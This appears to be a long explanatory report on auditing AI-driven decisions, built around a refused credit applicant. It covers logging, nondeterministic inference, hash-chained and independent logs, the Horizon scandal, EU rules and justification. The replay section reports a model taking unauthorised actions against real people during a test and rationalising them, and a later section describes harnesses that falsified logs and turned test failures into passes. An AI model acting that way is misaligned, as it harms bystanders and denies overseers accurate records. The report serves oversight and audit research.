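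A digest identifies a file but does not preserve it. A lender that has deleted its old model can use the digest to check whether a backup is the right one, but can't rerun the model without a backup. A digest also covers only the data used to calculate it. If that data did not include the credit file, two runs with identical digests could give Ms A different scores.

Azarang accepts that a digest of the source code is enough when the model is fixed, the instructions are stored with the code, the tools never change and the system retrieves no documents.

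### What platforms record by default

Most organisations will have only the records their software makes by default. In August 2026, Azarang published a survey of the documentation of 47 platforms. Twenty, such as GitHub Actions, were general tools for building and releasing software, and 27, such as Amazon Bedrock, were for running models and agents. For each platform, Azarang graded four kinds of record as made by default, available as an option, or absent. The table shows how many platforms make each kind of record by default.

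| Record | Software delivery (20 platforms) | Models and agents (27 platforms) |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the software or model file | 5 | 7 |
| Who approved a release, and when | 13 | 8 |
| Provenance of a build, model or agent configuration | 0 | 11 |
| Digest of the full configuration | 0 | 0 |

No platform recorded a digest of the full configuration by default. The closest equivalent on many platforms was a version label for all or most of the configuration, which 16 of the 27 model and agent platforms offered as standard.

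Azarang made each of the 188 grades twice, the second time without sight of the first, but used Claude for both passes. Agreement between the passes is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent people. On the full-configuration digest, the two passes gave the same grade for 43 of the 47 platforms. For the other four, the first pass had found a digest by default, and Azarang settled on a stricter grade.

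The zero depends partly on what counts as the full configuration. Ollama, a program for running models locally, computes a digest that covers the model's weights, prompt template, system instructions and parameters, but not the server settings. The result is still easy to challenge, because Azarang lists the pages behind each grade and a single counterexample would refute it.

The figure of 16 is an upper bound because vendors may overstate what their features do. It may also be out of date. OpenAI had scheduled its versioned prompts and agent builder to shut down on 30 November 2026, which would leave customers to keep version records themselves. Anthropic, meanwhile, was introducing numbered versions of an agent's model, instructions, tools and skills.

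Version labels can miss many changes to a model. Azarang cites research on the largest public registry of models, where about 41 per cent of changes to model weights appeared in neither the model's name nor its documentation. A lender can avoid this problem by saving its own copies and computing its own digests. This takes few resources, but the lender has to start before anything goes wrong, because it cannot compute a digest of old instructions once someone has overwritten them.

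### Identical settings, different text

A language model may give a different answer the second time, even if the lender has saved every part of the configuration. Some of this variation is deliberate. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and software usually picks each token at random from the likely candidates. The operator can remove this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the software always takes the highest-scoring token, or can repeat the same random choices by fixing a number called the seed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only this sampling, and the scores can also vary.

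A language model's token scores can vary between runs on the same input because computers round, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 down to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1000 and rounds 1008 up to 1010. Real processors keep more digits, but a language model does an enormous number of additions. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and all the later text depends on that choice.

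Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that the order of addition usually changes from one run to the next because of batching. A server handles several users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the software divides up the sums. The server would produce exactly the same output if it received exactly the same batch, but users can't control who else is sending requests, so the result looks random to them. The paper also argues that a common explanation, that many processors work at once and finish in an unpredictable order, doesn't apply to ordinary text generation.

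To measure the effect, the lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

The lab then rewrote the relevant routines to always add in the same order, regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. This made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the work took 42 seconds instead of 26. The slowdown has since shrunk. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports response times per token 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal ones, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes already in the same software.

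Reusing saved computation, like batching, can make the same request produce different outputs. Servers often save the intermediate results for the start of a conversation and reuse them when the next request begins the same way. This is common with agents, because they resend the whole conversation at every step. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested the effect of reuse on 80 multi-step tasks, sending one request at a time to rule out batching. Repeated runs matched in every token when reuse was switched off. Switching it on changed the output of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in 37.4 per cent of tasks at normal precision, and in 82.5 per cent when the model's weights were compressed to four bits each.

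The server was still deterministic in a sense, because restoring the same saved results reproduced the same output. But those results came from earlier requests, so a log of the current request would not contain them. The researchers also found that one program's command for erasing the saved results reported success without erasing them, so an operator who logged "cache cleared" before a replay would have unknowingly made a false entry.

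According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the graphics processors can change a model's responses, especially for models that reason at length, because a small early difference has more text to grow in. *Vosti* (2026) concludes that the whole system has to be deterministic, because making the arithmetic deterministic does not help if the scheduler or the cache gives it different inputs.

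None of this necessarily makes a model worse on average. *Same Request, Different Answer* found that reuse changed some answers to maths questions from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. But Ms A has only one application, and its outcome could change even if the model's average accuracy doesn't.

The simplest precaution is to save the output itself. A lender that has stored the text does not need a replay to find out what it said, and a replay that comes out differently does not prove that the stored text is false. Rerunning an agent live could also send Ms A a second refusal, or fetch a credit file that the agency has since corrected. The investigator therefore has to give the agent its recorded tool results, or simulated ones.

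### What a replay leaves unexplained

A lender that solves all these problems, and even saves every intermediate number in the calculation, might still not know which facts about the applicant mattered. The people who run a neural network can usually see its numbers, but there are too many of them, and they are not labelled with what they represent.

A log of the model's written reasoning is easier to read but also easy to overrate. A genuine log proves that the model produced those words before it gave its answer, but the experiments with planted hints showed that the words may not describe what caused the answer. Storing the text more securely does not make it more faithful.

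Most good explanations still draw on records. Records can rule out a cause that came too late to affect the output, and they provide the starting point for a replay with one thing changed.

That test needs more care when the system can give different answers to the same input. If a researcher removes a comma from the question about Feynman, reruns it once and gets "New York City", the comma may not be the reason, because the lab got that answer eight times in 1,000 without changing anything. The researcher has to run both versions many times and compare how often each answer appears, or use a server that gives identical results for identical requests.

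### Replaying an incident with the facts changed

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used this method to investigate a real incident. During a security test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people unconnected with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In the transcript, the model called these people "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. A reader might reasonably conclude that the model acted this way because it thought the people were simulated.

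Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers generated such a summary from the transcript up to just before a key action and added information to it, for example that the person concerned was a real human with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions, so the model could not affect anyone. In separate runs, they gave the model the same summary and asked it directly about the person and the limits of the test.

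With about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the conduct would be harmful and outside the limits. But with up to 16 additions, it still went ahead in every run. When the researchers also added a section explicitly forbidding the conduct, it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

This counts heavily against the simple explanation. If a mistaken belief about the people had been the only cause of the conduct, correct information should have reduced it, but it did not. Explicitly prohibiting the conduct usually worked. The researchers favour the explanation of "motivated reasoning", in which the model's reasoning is biased towards concluding that its approach is acceptable. In support, they found that the model often gave invalid grounds for thinking the people were simulated. For example, it commonly inferred that a person was an AI agent from a file that human users of AI coding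 tools also keep.

The experiment does not show that beliefs were irrelevant, though. The additions changed what the model had read, and the direct questions came in separate runs, so a model could answer correctly when asked and still assume during the task that everything around it was staged. In some runs, the model reasoned this way. The experiment was also not an exact replay, because the model worked from an edited summary with simulated results. Models may also notice that a situation is artificial. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

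Even so, they learned much more from the replays than they could have from the transcript. Across the models they tested, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which a model went ahead contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, an investigator would have had no stated view on the matter to assess.

### Logging rules

The EU has the most explicit legal requirement for such records. Article 12 of the AI Act, passed in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks, monitor the system once it is on the market and oversee its operation. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the article lists minimum contents, including the time of each use and the input that led to a match. It has no such list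 for credit scoring, and it does not require anyone to be able to replay a decision.

The requirement does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. The change took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so Ms A's lender has until December 2027. Until then, any duty to keep logs of her case would have to come from other law, such as banking or data protection rules.

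Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. ISO/IEC 24970 is the international project on logging by AI systems. The draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the European Commission has published a reference to a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. An international standard does not have this legal effect unless Europe adopts it.

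International experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 made a more ambitious, though non-binding, proposal for agents. Their ten principles for managing agents include auditability, which they define as the ability of authorised people to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. They want developers to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions.

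The last item differs from the others because software can log which documents an agent retrieved and when, but can't observe their influence in the same way. If the agent states in the log that a document was decisive, that is a self-explanation, and someone would have to rerun the agent without the document to check it.

### Who has the records

Ms A would complain to the lender that refused her. But the lender may have rented its scoring model from a software company, which may run it on a cloud provider's servers, and the mistake began with a file from a credit agency. The 2024 text of the AI Act requires both the provider of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, but only those under their control. The lender could therefore meet its own duty and still be unable to tell Ms A what happened.

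*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar case. A bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage, and the bank's underwriters later tell the customer that it was unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was live, which instructions and settings were active, who had approved them and whether anyone had made emergency changes. In many organisations, this information is scattered across development tools, configuration files and emails. The base model also came from an outside provider, so the bank never had some of the model's history.

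Ojewale and colleagues propose that organisations use shared identifiers and a common event format, so that an investigator can connect the bank's records to the provider's even if neither set is complete. This depends on providers recording and disclosing the information needed to do so. Azarang cites *Silent Updates*, a study of nine companies that offer their own models and seven that host models for others. None published enough for an outsider to check that the model being served was the one in the documentation.

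A lender that buys its model from a supplier is better placed to ask for such records before it signs the contract than after Ms A complains. It could require the supplier to report the exact model version with every score, give notice of changes, and keep old versions available for replay for as long as applicants can bring a claim, which may be much longer than six months.

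## What a record can prove about what happened

Suppose the lender obtains every log it needs and tells a regulator that an officer reviews each refusal before it goes out. The log lists 300 refusals, each with an earlier entry for an officer's review. These entries support the lender's claim but don't prove it, because the log would look the same if the software had once sent a refusal by itself and logged nothing.

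*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) sets out when records can settle a claim like this. Someone first has to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records an auditor needs, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must be able to get the records and must know who writes each one. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test before anyone opens a log. Zhao adapts the test from accounting, where auditors accept a job only after checking that there are suitable criteria and that they can obtain the evidence. Agreeing on the terms beforehand also stops a firm from looking at the records and then deciding what counts as a review.

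The verdict is "contradicted" if the records show that an action covered by the claim broke the policy. It is "supported" if they show that they captured every such action and that each complied. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record. Nian and colleagues use "undecidable" in the same way for single actions. If a policy requires approval before an agent uses a tool, and the log has no field for approvals, nobody can check compliance, however many events the log contains.

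### Two histories, one log

Zhao's central result concerns any fixed rule that takes records and returns one of the three verdicts. The rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. Two possible histories can leave identical records. In one, the lender sent 300 refusals and an officer reviewed them all. In the other, the lender sent 301, and the extra one was neither reviewed nor logged.

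1. The rule sees only the records, so it gives the same verdict for both histories.
2. "Supported" would be wrong for the history with 301 refusals.
3. "Contradicted" would be wrong for the history with 300.
4. A sound rule must therefore return "undecidable".

A record cannot prove a claim if the same record could exist whether the claim was true or false. If a lender's log lists 300 refusals, all reviewed, an auditor who has only that log cannot prove that every refusal was reviewed, because the software could have failed to log an unreviewed one. Another thousand reviewed refusals in the log would make no difference. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that would have shown any violation. For example, if a separate mail service sent all the lender's letters and its own log also listed 300 refusals, that would rule out a 301st.

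Refuting the claim takes much less evidence. One refusal that certainly went out without a review is enough, whatever else is missing from the log. But the auditor needs to know that the review never happened, not just that it wasn't recorded, so the record of reviews has to be complete for the relevant period. If the rule were instead a ban on emailing a certain address, one reliable record of such an email would be enough to show that the ban was broken.

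This is a strict standard. The lemma does not imply that the two histories are equally likely. A regulator who knows the lender's software well might reasonably believe that it has never skipped an entry, but that confidence would come from knowing the software, not from the log. Zhao also leaves out sampling and materiality (whether an error is big enough to matter), which auditors use to reach conclusions from incomplete evidence.

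### One firm's emails in March

Zhao applies the method to an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Its authorization server issues permissions, called grants, and every external email must pass through the firm's mail gateway. Zhao rewrites the statement as a claim an auditor can check.

| Element | The rewritten claim |
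|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: every external email with an attachment must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's digest, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out |
| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent to external addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's own log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the gateway's log of deliveries |
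| Decision rule | The three verdicts above, with the gateway's log, if complete, as evidence that no email is missing |

The new claim is narrower than the original. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it lets a person approve several documents for one recipient in a single grant. Zhao defends such batches by arguing that people who have to confirm every action may start approving without thinking.

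In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and lets the agent email any domain. The configuration helps the auditor judge what the agent could do, but it contains no emails, so the auditor cannot tell whether the March claim is true.

State B adds the records of one email. The server logged a user's approval of a grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged a delivery to the same recipient at 10:02:15, with a matching digest for the attachment. This email complied with the policy. To support the claim about March, the auditor would have to match every other delivery in the same way.

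State C contains an email to a press address. The agent's log shows that someone using the user's account clicked to confirm the email in the chat window, and the gateway logged its delivery. But the server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no grant for the email. This contradicts the March claim, and evidence about other emails cannot change that.

This verdict applies only to the rewritten claim. The user may well have read the email and decided to send it, which would be approval in the ordinary sense. The policy requires a grant because the agent's own software wrote the confirmation. If that confirmation were the only record of an approval, the same log could exist even if nobody had approved anything, and the lemma would apply again. The same problem arises if an independent record omits what the person approved. Zhao notes that a draft internet standard for agents requires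 logs to include the requested action but does not require details such as the recipient. A firm could meet that minimum and still be unable to show that a person had approved this email to this address.

In State D, the agent's log contains no grant for another email, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour during a storage migration. The lost log may have contained the grant, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor records the verdict on this email as undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate failure.

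State E is the most useful example for anyone who buys or sells "tamper-proof" logs. The agent's log passes every check of its signature and hash chain and lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway's log shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypasses its log, or its software may have failed to save the entry. An employee may also have sent it, since the agent shares its account with people. The authorization server has no matching grant, but without another record that identifies the sender, nobody can say whether the agent broke the policy.

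### What a hash chain protects

A hash chain uses digests like those that identify a model or a file. Each entry includes the digest of the entry before it, so altering one entry changes every later digest.

In a toy version, the numbers 12, 30 and 45 stand for three emails. Each digest is the last two digits of the sum of the email's number and 7 times the previous digest. With a starting value of zero, the digests are 12, 14 and 43. If someone later changes the 30 to 31, an auditor who recalculates the digests will get 15 and 50 for the second and third, which don't match the stored 14 and 43. Real digests are much longer, and good hash functions make it impractical to find a different entry with the same digest.

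Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate the stored digests as well. To guard against this, the firm can deposit the latest digest, 43, with an outsider as a checkpoint. It can also sign the log. A digital signature is a string that software computes from the data and a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. It proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly this data. But if the firm has the key, it can also sign a rewritten log, so a signature can't replace the checkpoint.

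Now suppose the agent never logs the second email. The log contains only 12 and 45, the digests are 12 and 29, and the firm deposits 29 with the outsider. Every check succeeds because nobody has altered the log, so it has integrity even though it is incomplete.

Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of records on a scale that runs from no protection, through append-only and hash-chained logs, to signed logs. This protection is useful because it would stop Ms A's lender from quietly editing her entries after she complained. But it doesn't affect what the software originally recorded or left out, so a log with a missing email could still get the top grade.

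### Keeping a second log

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this with real software. An agent's harness is the program that runs it, passes messages between the model and its tools, and usually also writes the log. The researchers added a hash chain to the log of a coding harness called aider and made the harness write false records. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs, but a separate log that the researchers kept outside the harness revealed all 28 false records.

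This outside log, or ledger, records every message between the harness and the model, every process that starts and every file that changes. Software then compares the ledger with the harness's log to find events that the harness's log omits, as well as entries that may be fabricated because the ledger has no record of them.

Finding all 28 was the easiest test, because the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before the runs and checked each record without seeing the original. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. On another set, in five log formats, it found 109 of 115 alterations. The false alarms on that set are harder to judge, because the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records with only the exceptions named in advance, but just one after the researchers added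 more.

The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, requested a single call, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. This and a similar fault left tool calls missing from the logs of 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs in one set. Each log looked orderly, and its contents were true. Incomplete logs should therefore worry even people who trust the firm concerned, because an honest programmer can cause an omission by not thinking an event worth saving.

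Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second log. Dai and colleagues asked three models to judge altered and unaltered records. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49 per cent of the altered records and 5 per cent of the unaltered ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85 and 42 per cent. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37 and 10 per cent. They did not have the ledger, so they could only look for signs of tampering within a single account, and a carefully altered account may contain none.

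Few organisations keep a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept one.

### What the proofs assume

Zhao's proofs depend on assumptions about who can write what. The table shows what happens to the verdicts on the firm's emails if one of these assumptions is false.

| Assumption | If it is false |
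|---|---|
| The agent and the team that runs it may leave actions out of their log but never invent them | The agent's own entry no longer proves that it sent the press email, so the contradiction in State C needs better evidence of the sender |
| Independent writers, such as the gateway, record accurately, and the agent's team cannot alter their logs | A missing grant could be the server's error and a matching one could be a forgery, so neither "contradicted" nor "supported" is safe |
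| An approval from a signed-in account comes from the account's holder | Someone else, or the agent itself, could have approved a grant, so a matching grant no longer supports the claim, although a missing one still contradicts it |

The auditor has to establish separately that each log is complete. If an email can leave the firm without passing through the gateway, for example, the gateway's log cannot support the claim about March.

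The assumption that nobody invents entries is reasonable when an entry counts against the people who wrote it. A firm, for example, has little reason to make up an email that breaks its own policy. The assumption is much less safe when an entry favours its writers, and Dai and colleagues showed how easily a harness can add invented text.

A second log can also be wrong if it gets its information from the same source as the first. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached either the model or the log. The ledger of messages contained the same false result as the harness's log, so their agreement was not evidence that the test had passed. The ledger of processes was unaffected because it recorded exit codes, the numbers programs return to signal success or failure. It revealed the false pass in all 11 runs that had a failed result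 to change.

A record can be independent of the agent and still be under the firm's control. In Zhao's example, the firm's own IT staff export the gateway's log. Dai and colleagues address this weakness by comparing their ledger with copies kept by the model's provider, and all 708 model calls matched exactly. A provider's copy cannot show what the agent did with its tools, but it is much harder for the firm to change.

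### Horizon

The case of Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, shows how much damage can result when people treat a disputed record as independent. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches, had to account for any money that Horizon showed as missing. According to BCS (2025), the professional body for IT in Britain, more than 900 of them were wrongfully prosecuted between 1999 and 2015. Many were convicted of theft or false accounting after faulty software made it look as though money was missing.

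Zhao's lemma applies directly to Horizon, which could show the same shortfall whether a subpostmaster had taken the money or the software had made a mistake. Nobody could tell from that figure alone which had happened, and sealing it with a hash chain would only have preserved any error in it. A court would have needed records from elsewhere, such as a bank's data on the same transactions, or evidence about the software's faults.

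English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the UK government's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). A defendant who disputes a computer's output must therefore first show that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution then has to prove that it was not. Until 2000, anyone who wanted to use a computer's output as evidence had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think misuse had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the output. The Law Commission had recommended repealing this rule in 1997.

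That first step is difficult. *The Data Bill*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly, argues that a defendant without access to the system is unlikely to have the necessary evidence. In Zhao's terms, the presumption turns an undecidable claim into a supported one and leaves the person with the least access responsible for finding the missing record. What the Post Office and the system's supplier, Fujitsu, knew is therefore crucial. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) lists among the inquiry's subjects how the Post Office gathered and presented its evidence, and what senior executives at both organisations knew about the system's problems and when. The first volume of the final report covers the human impact and compensation.

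There is a practical case for some presumption, because software now produces evidence in a great many prosecutions, including those for driving offences, and proving that every machine worked could slow the courts badly. In its call for evidence, the government suggested limiting reform to evidence that software generates, including AI output, and excluding what a device merely records, such as text messages between people. Ms A's score would clearly count as generated evidence. An agent's log is harder to classify, since it contains both the model's own text and a record of events.

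The presumption has so far survived. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed abolishing it through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. Computer evidence would have been admissible if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament's transcript, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), shows that Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, had the impression that the minister wanted to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. He also noted that, according to the minister's letter about other countries, German systems must meet formal test protocols before anyone can rely on their output. He added that courts in such countries still functioned.

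The bill became law on 29 April 2026, as Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026) records. Arbuthnot had accepted the minister's approach but complained, in the Parallel Parliament transcript, that it left the presumption in place. Chakrabarti said the outcome would depend on the detail of the court rules and the guidance to prosecutors.

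## Giving reasons for a decision, as opposed to describing how it was made

Ms A could learn from a complete and accurate log that the officer refused her because her score was above 0.45, but not whether 0.45 is a fair threshold. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) discusses a similar case, a rejected credit card application, and points out that people who ask "why?" in that situation want a justification as well as a causal explanation.

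A reason can be a cause, such as the reason a bridge collapsed, or a consideration in favour of an action, such as a reason to close a bridge. The two are easy to confuse when people make decisions, because believing that a consideration favours an action often causes people to take it. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) therefore distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which show that the action is right or at least permissible. In their example, John gives blood because he suspects he has an infection and knows the donation service will test for it. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

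A scoring model has no motives, so an explanation of its output can only give causes. The reasons for a decision are those of the people who built the model, chose the cut-off and acted on the score.

In 1938, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew a related distinction between how a thinker finds a result, which he called the context of discovery, and how the thinker defends it to others, which he called the context of justification. The chemist August Kekulé, for example, said that the ring structure of benzene came to him as he dozed and saw a snake seize its own tail. The dream belongs to the context of discovery, while the evidence that benzene has a ring belongs to the context of justification and is equally strong whether or not he had the dream.

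In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) applies the distinction to judges. Intuition and personal bias may affect how a judge reaches a decision, but the judgment has to rest on legal sources, and nobody expects it to describe which of the judge's neurons fired. Górski also compares a credit score to an expert's opinion. A Polish court is not bound by its expert's opinion, and if it follows that opinion, it must do more than report that the expert has decided. On this view, a bank that relies on an outside credit score must give its customer more than the score itself.

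### Rule traces and the missing rationale

Computer scientists met this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, long before neural networks were common. They were building expert systems, which gave advice by applying rules based on specialists' knowledge. Such a program could print a trace listing the rules it had applied, in order. The trace was a faithful explanation, but users still found it unsatisfying.

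In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) worked on a program from MIT that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that becomes poisonous not far above the useful dose. The program could translate its own code into English. For calcium, the translation was that if the level in the patient's blood was above 10, the program set "the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" to 0.75 and added hypercalcemia to a list. A doctor could not tell from this why calcium mattered.

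In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. Some asked how it calculated a figure, while others wanted a justification. One, for example, asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. The program could not have given this answer, because its programmers had used this medical knowledge to write the rules but had not included it in the program. Swartout compares this to a recipe, which a cook can follow without knowing what the baking powder is for.

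XPLAIN was an attempt to keep that knowledge. It used a second program to write the advice program, and saved the grounds for each rule as it went:

1. The developer entered medical facts. Digitalis, high calcium and low potassium all increase the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm called ventricular fibrillation.
2. The developer also entered general principles of treatment. One was to give less of a drug to any patient with a condition that adds to the drug's dangerous effects.
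3. The second program searched the facts for conditions that fitted this principle, found high calcium and low potassium, and wrote a rule for each.
4. It stored the path from the principle and the facts to the finished rule.

When a doctor asked why the new program needed the patient's potassium level, it could use the stored path to explain that low potassium and digitalis both make fibrillation more likely, so it would reduce the dose if potassium was low.

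XPLAIN's justifications also accurately described where its rules came from, because each rule was created from the reasons in its justification. Ms A's lender has no such record for its model, because a computer fitted the model's numbers to past borrowers and nobody gave a reason for any of them. XPLAIN had a smaller gap of the same kind. The developer supplied any numerical weights it needed, so it could justify a lower dose but not a reduction of exactly a quarter. Similarly, only the people who chose the lender's cut-off of 0.45 can give the reasons for it.

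In *Reconstructive Explanation*, Wick and Thompson moved further away from the trace. They argued that a list of detailed steps suits the engineers who maintain a system better than the people who use it, and that a good explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning and add knowledge of the subject. They therefore treated explanation as a separate problem, to be solved after the system had its answer, and developed the idea in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992). Doctors do something similar when they leave the false starts out of their explanation of a diagnosis and give the patient the findings that best support it.

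A reconstructive explanation argues for a conclusion through steps the system may never have taken. It does no harm as long as readers don't mistake it for an account of how the system reached that conclusion. Reconstruction from records is different because it has to establish what really happened.

### Norms and agreement

Many AI researchers now use a definition under which a justification explains why a decision is a good one, and "may or may not do so by explaining how it was made". *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes this definition from a survey of the field.

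The computer scientists Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer added an account of what makes a decision good. Tajouri and colleagues report that the pair call explanations descriptive and intrinsic because they convey knowledge about the system itself. The pair call justifications normative and extrinsic because judging an outcome requires an outside standard, such as a law or an ethical rule.

Tajouri and colleagues illustrate the approach with an applicant whose debt-to-income ratio is above a lender's limit of 45 per cent. The lender cites its credit policy and the consumer credit rules behind it. The applicant objects that a new permanent job has raised their income. The lender replies that the limit protects borrowers from taking on too much debt, and that the lender has to treat everyone alike. This is a reasonable defence of the limit, but it does not answer the objection. If the applicant's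 income has risen, the lender may have calculated the ratio from an out-of-date figure.

Unlike Henin and Le Métayer, Tajouri and colleagues think a justification doesn't have to cite an external norm but must seek the agreement of the person who receives it. They take the idea of seeking agreement from the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, who judged an argument by whether it won over its audience. They also turn the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's classification of the ways people can act rationally into four models, each of which can serve as an explanation or a justification.

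| Model | As an explanation | As a justification | What a lender might say to justify a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | A correct account of how the system works | The system meets scientific and technical standards | "The model predicted defaults well when we tested it" |
| Norm-oriented | The norms that the designers actually followed | The system or its result complies with a norm | "Credit law requires us to check that you can repay" |
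| Expressive | The values that the designers built in, perhaps without realising it | The system reflects values that the recipient shares | "We don't want to push our customers into debt" |
| Communicative | A discussion that helps the recipient understand | A discussion in which the recipient can challenge the decision and come to see it as legitimate | "Tell us what you think we got wrong, and we will answer" |

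Under the norm-oriented model, a justification can appeal to a norm that played no part in the design. A lender might discover after building a system that it complies with a fairness rule. The lender could then cite the rule to justify the system, but could not truthfully say that the rule explains why the system works as it does.

### French university admissions

Tajouri and colleagues apply the four models to Parcoursup, the national platform that has handled applications to French universities since 2018. Parcoursup replaced a system that often used lotteries to choose between equally good candidates for popular subjects such as medicine and law. A lottery is easy to explain fully to a rejected candidate, but in December 2017 France's highest administrative court found that these lotteries had no legal basis.

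The new platform matches students to courses with the Gale-Shapley algorithm, a procedure for pairing two groups according to their preferences. The Education Ministry offers technical help with it, but Tajouri and colleagues find that this help doesn't address what students want to know, such as whether a particular course is a sensible choice for them. The ministry also says that the platform complies with the law, which rejected applicants mostly don't dispute. They object that a good student deserves a place, so the ministry is justifying its decisions by a different norm from the one the applicants use.

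The expressive and communicative models do no better. Families complain of a dehumanised process in which everybody hides behind the algorithm. Regional authorities receive around 23,000 formal appeals a year, and a single department may receive between 500 and 1,000 further requests. Some universities answer these with form letters.

The worst problem concerns master's degrees, which have their own platform. Tajouri and colleagues cite research by Allouch and Espagno-Abadie in which the director of a law programme said that selection was based on grades in practice, although the regulations prohibit this. The platform then lists a rejected candidate's level as "satisfactory" and an admitted candidate's as "excellent". One rejected applicant, who wanted to become a notary, had good marks and had done internships in the profession. She could not tell whether anybody had considered them, and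 the stated ground for her rejection concealed how the programme had chosen.

### A persuasive falsehood

If a justification succeeds whenever its recipient accepts it, a convincing lie could count as a successful justification. Tajouri and colleagues raise this problem themselves, using the example of a company whose software rejects all job applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood. The company says it hires nearby to support the local economy, but its real aim is to exclude people from poorer or more ethnically diverse areas. Some of the rejected applicants might well find the official reason acceptable.

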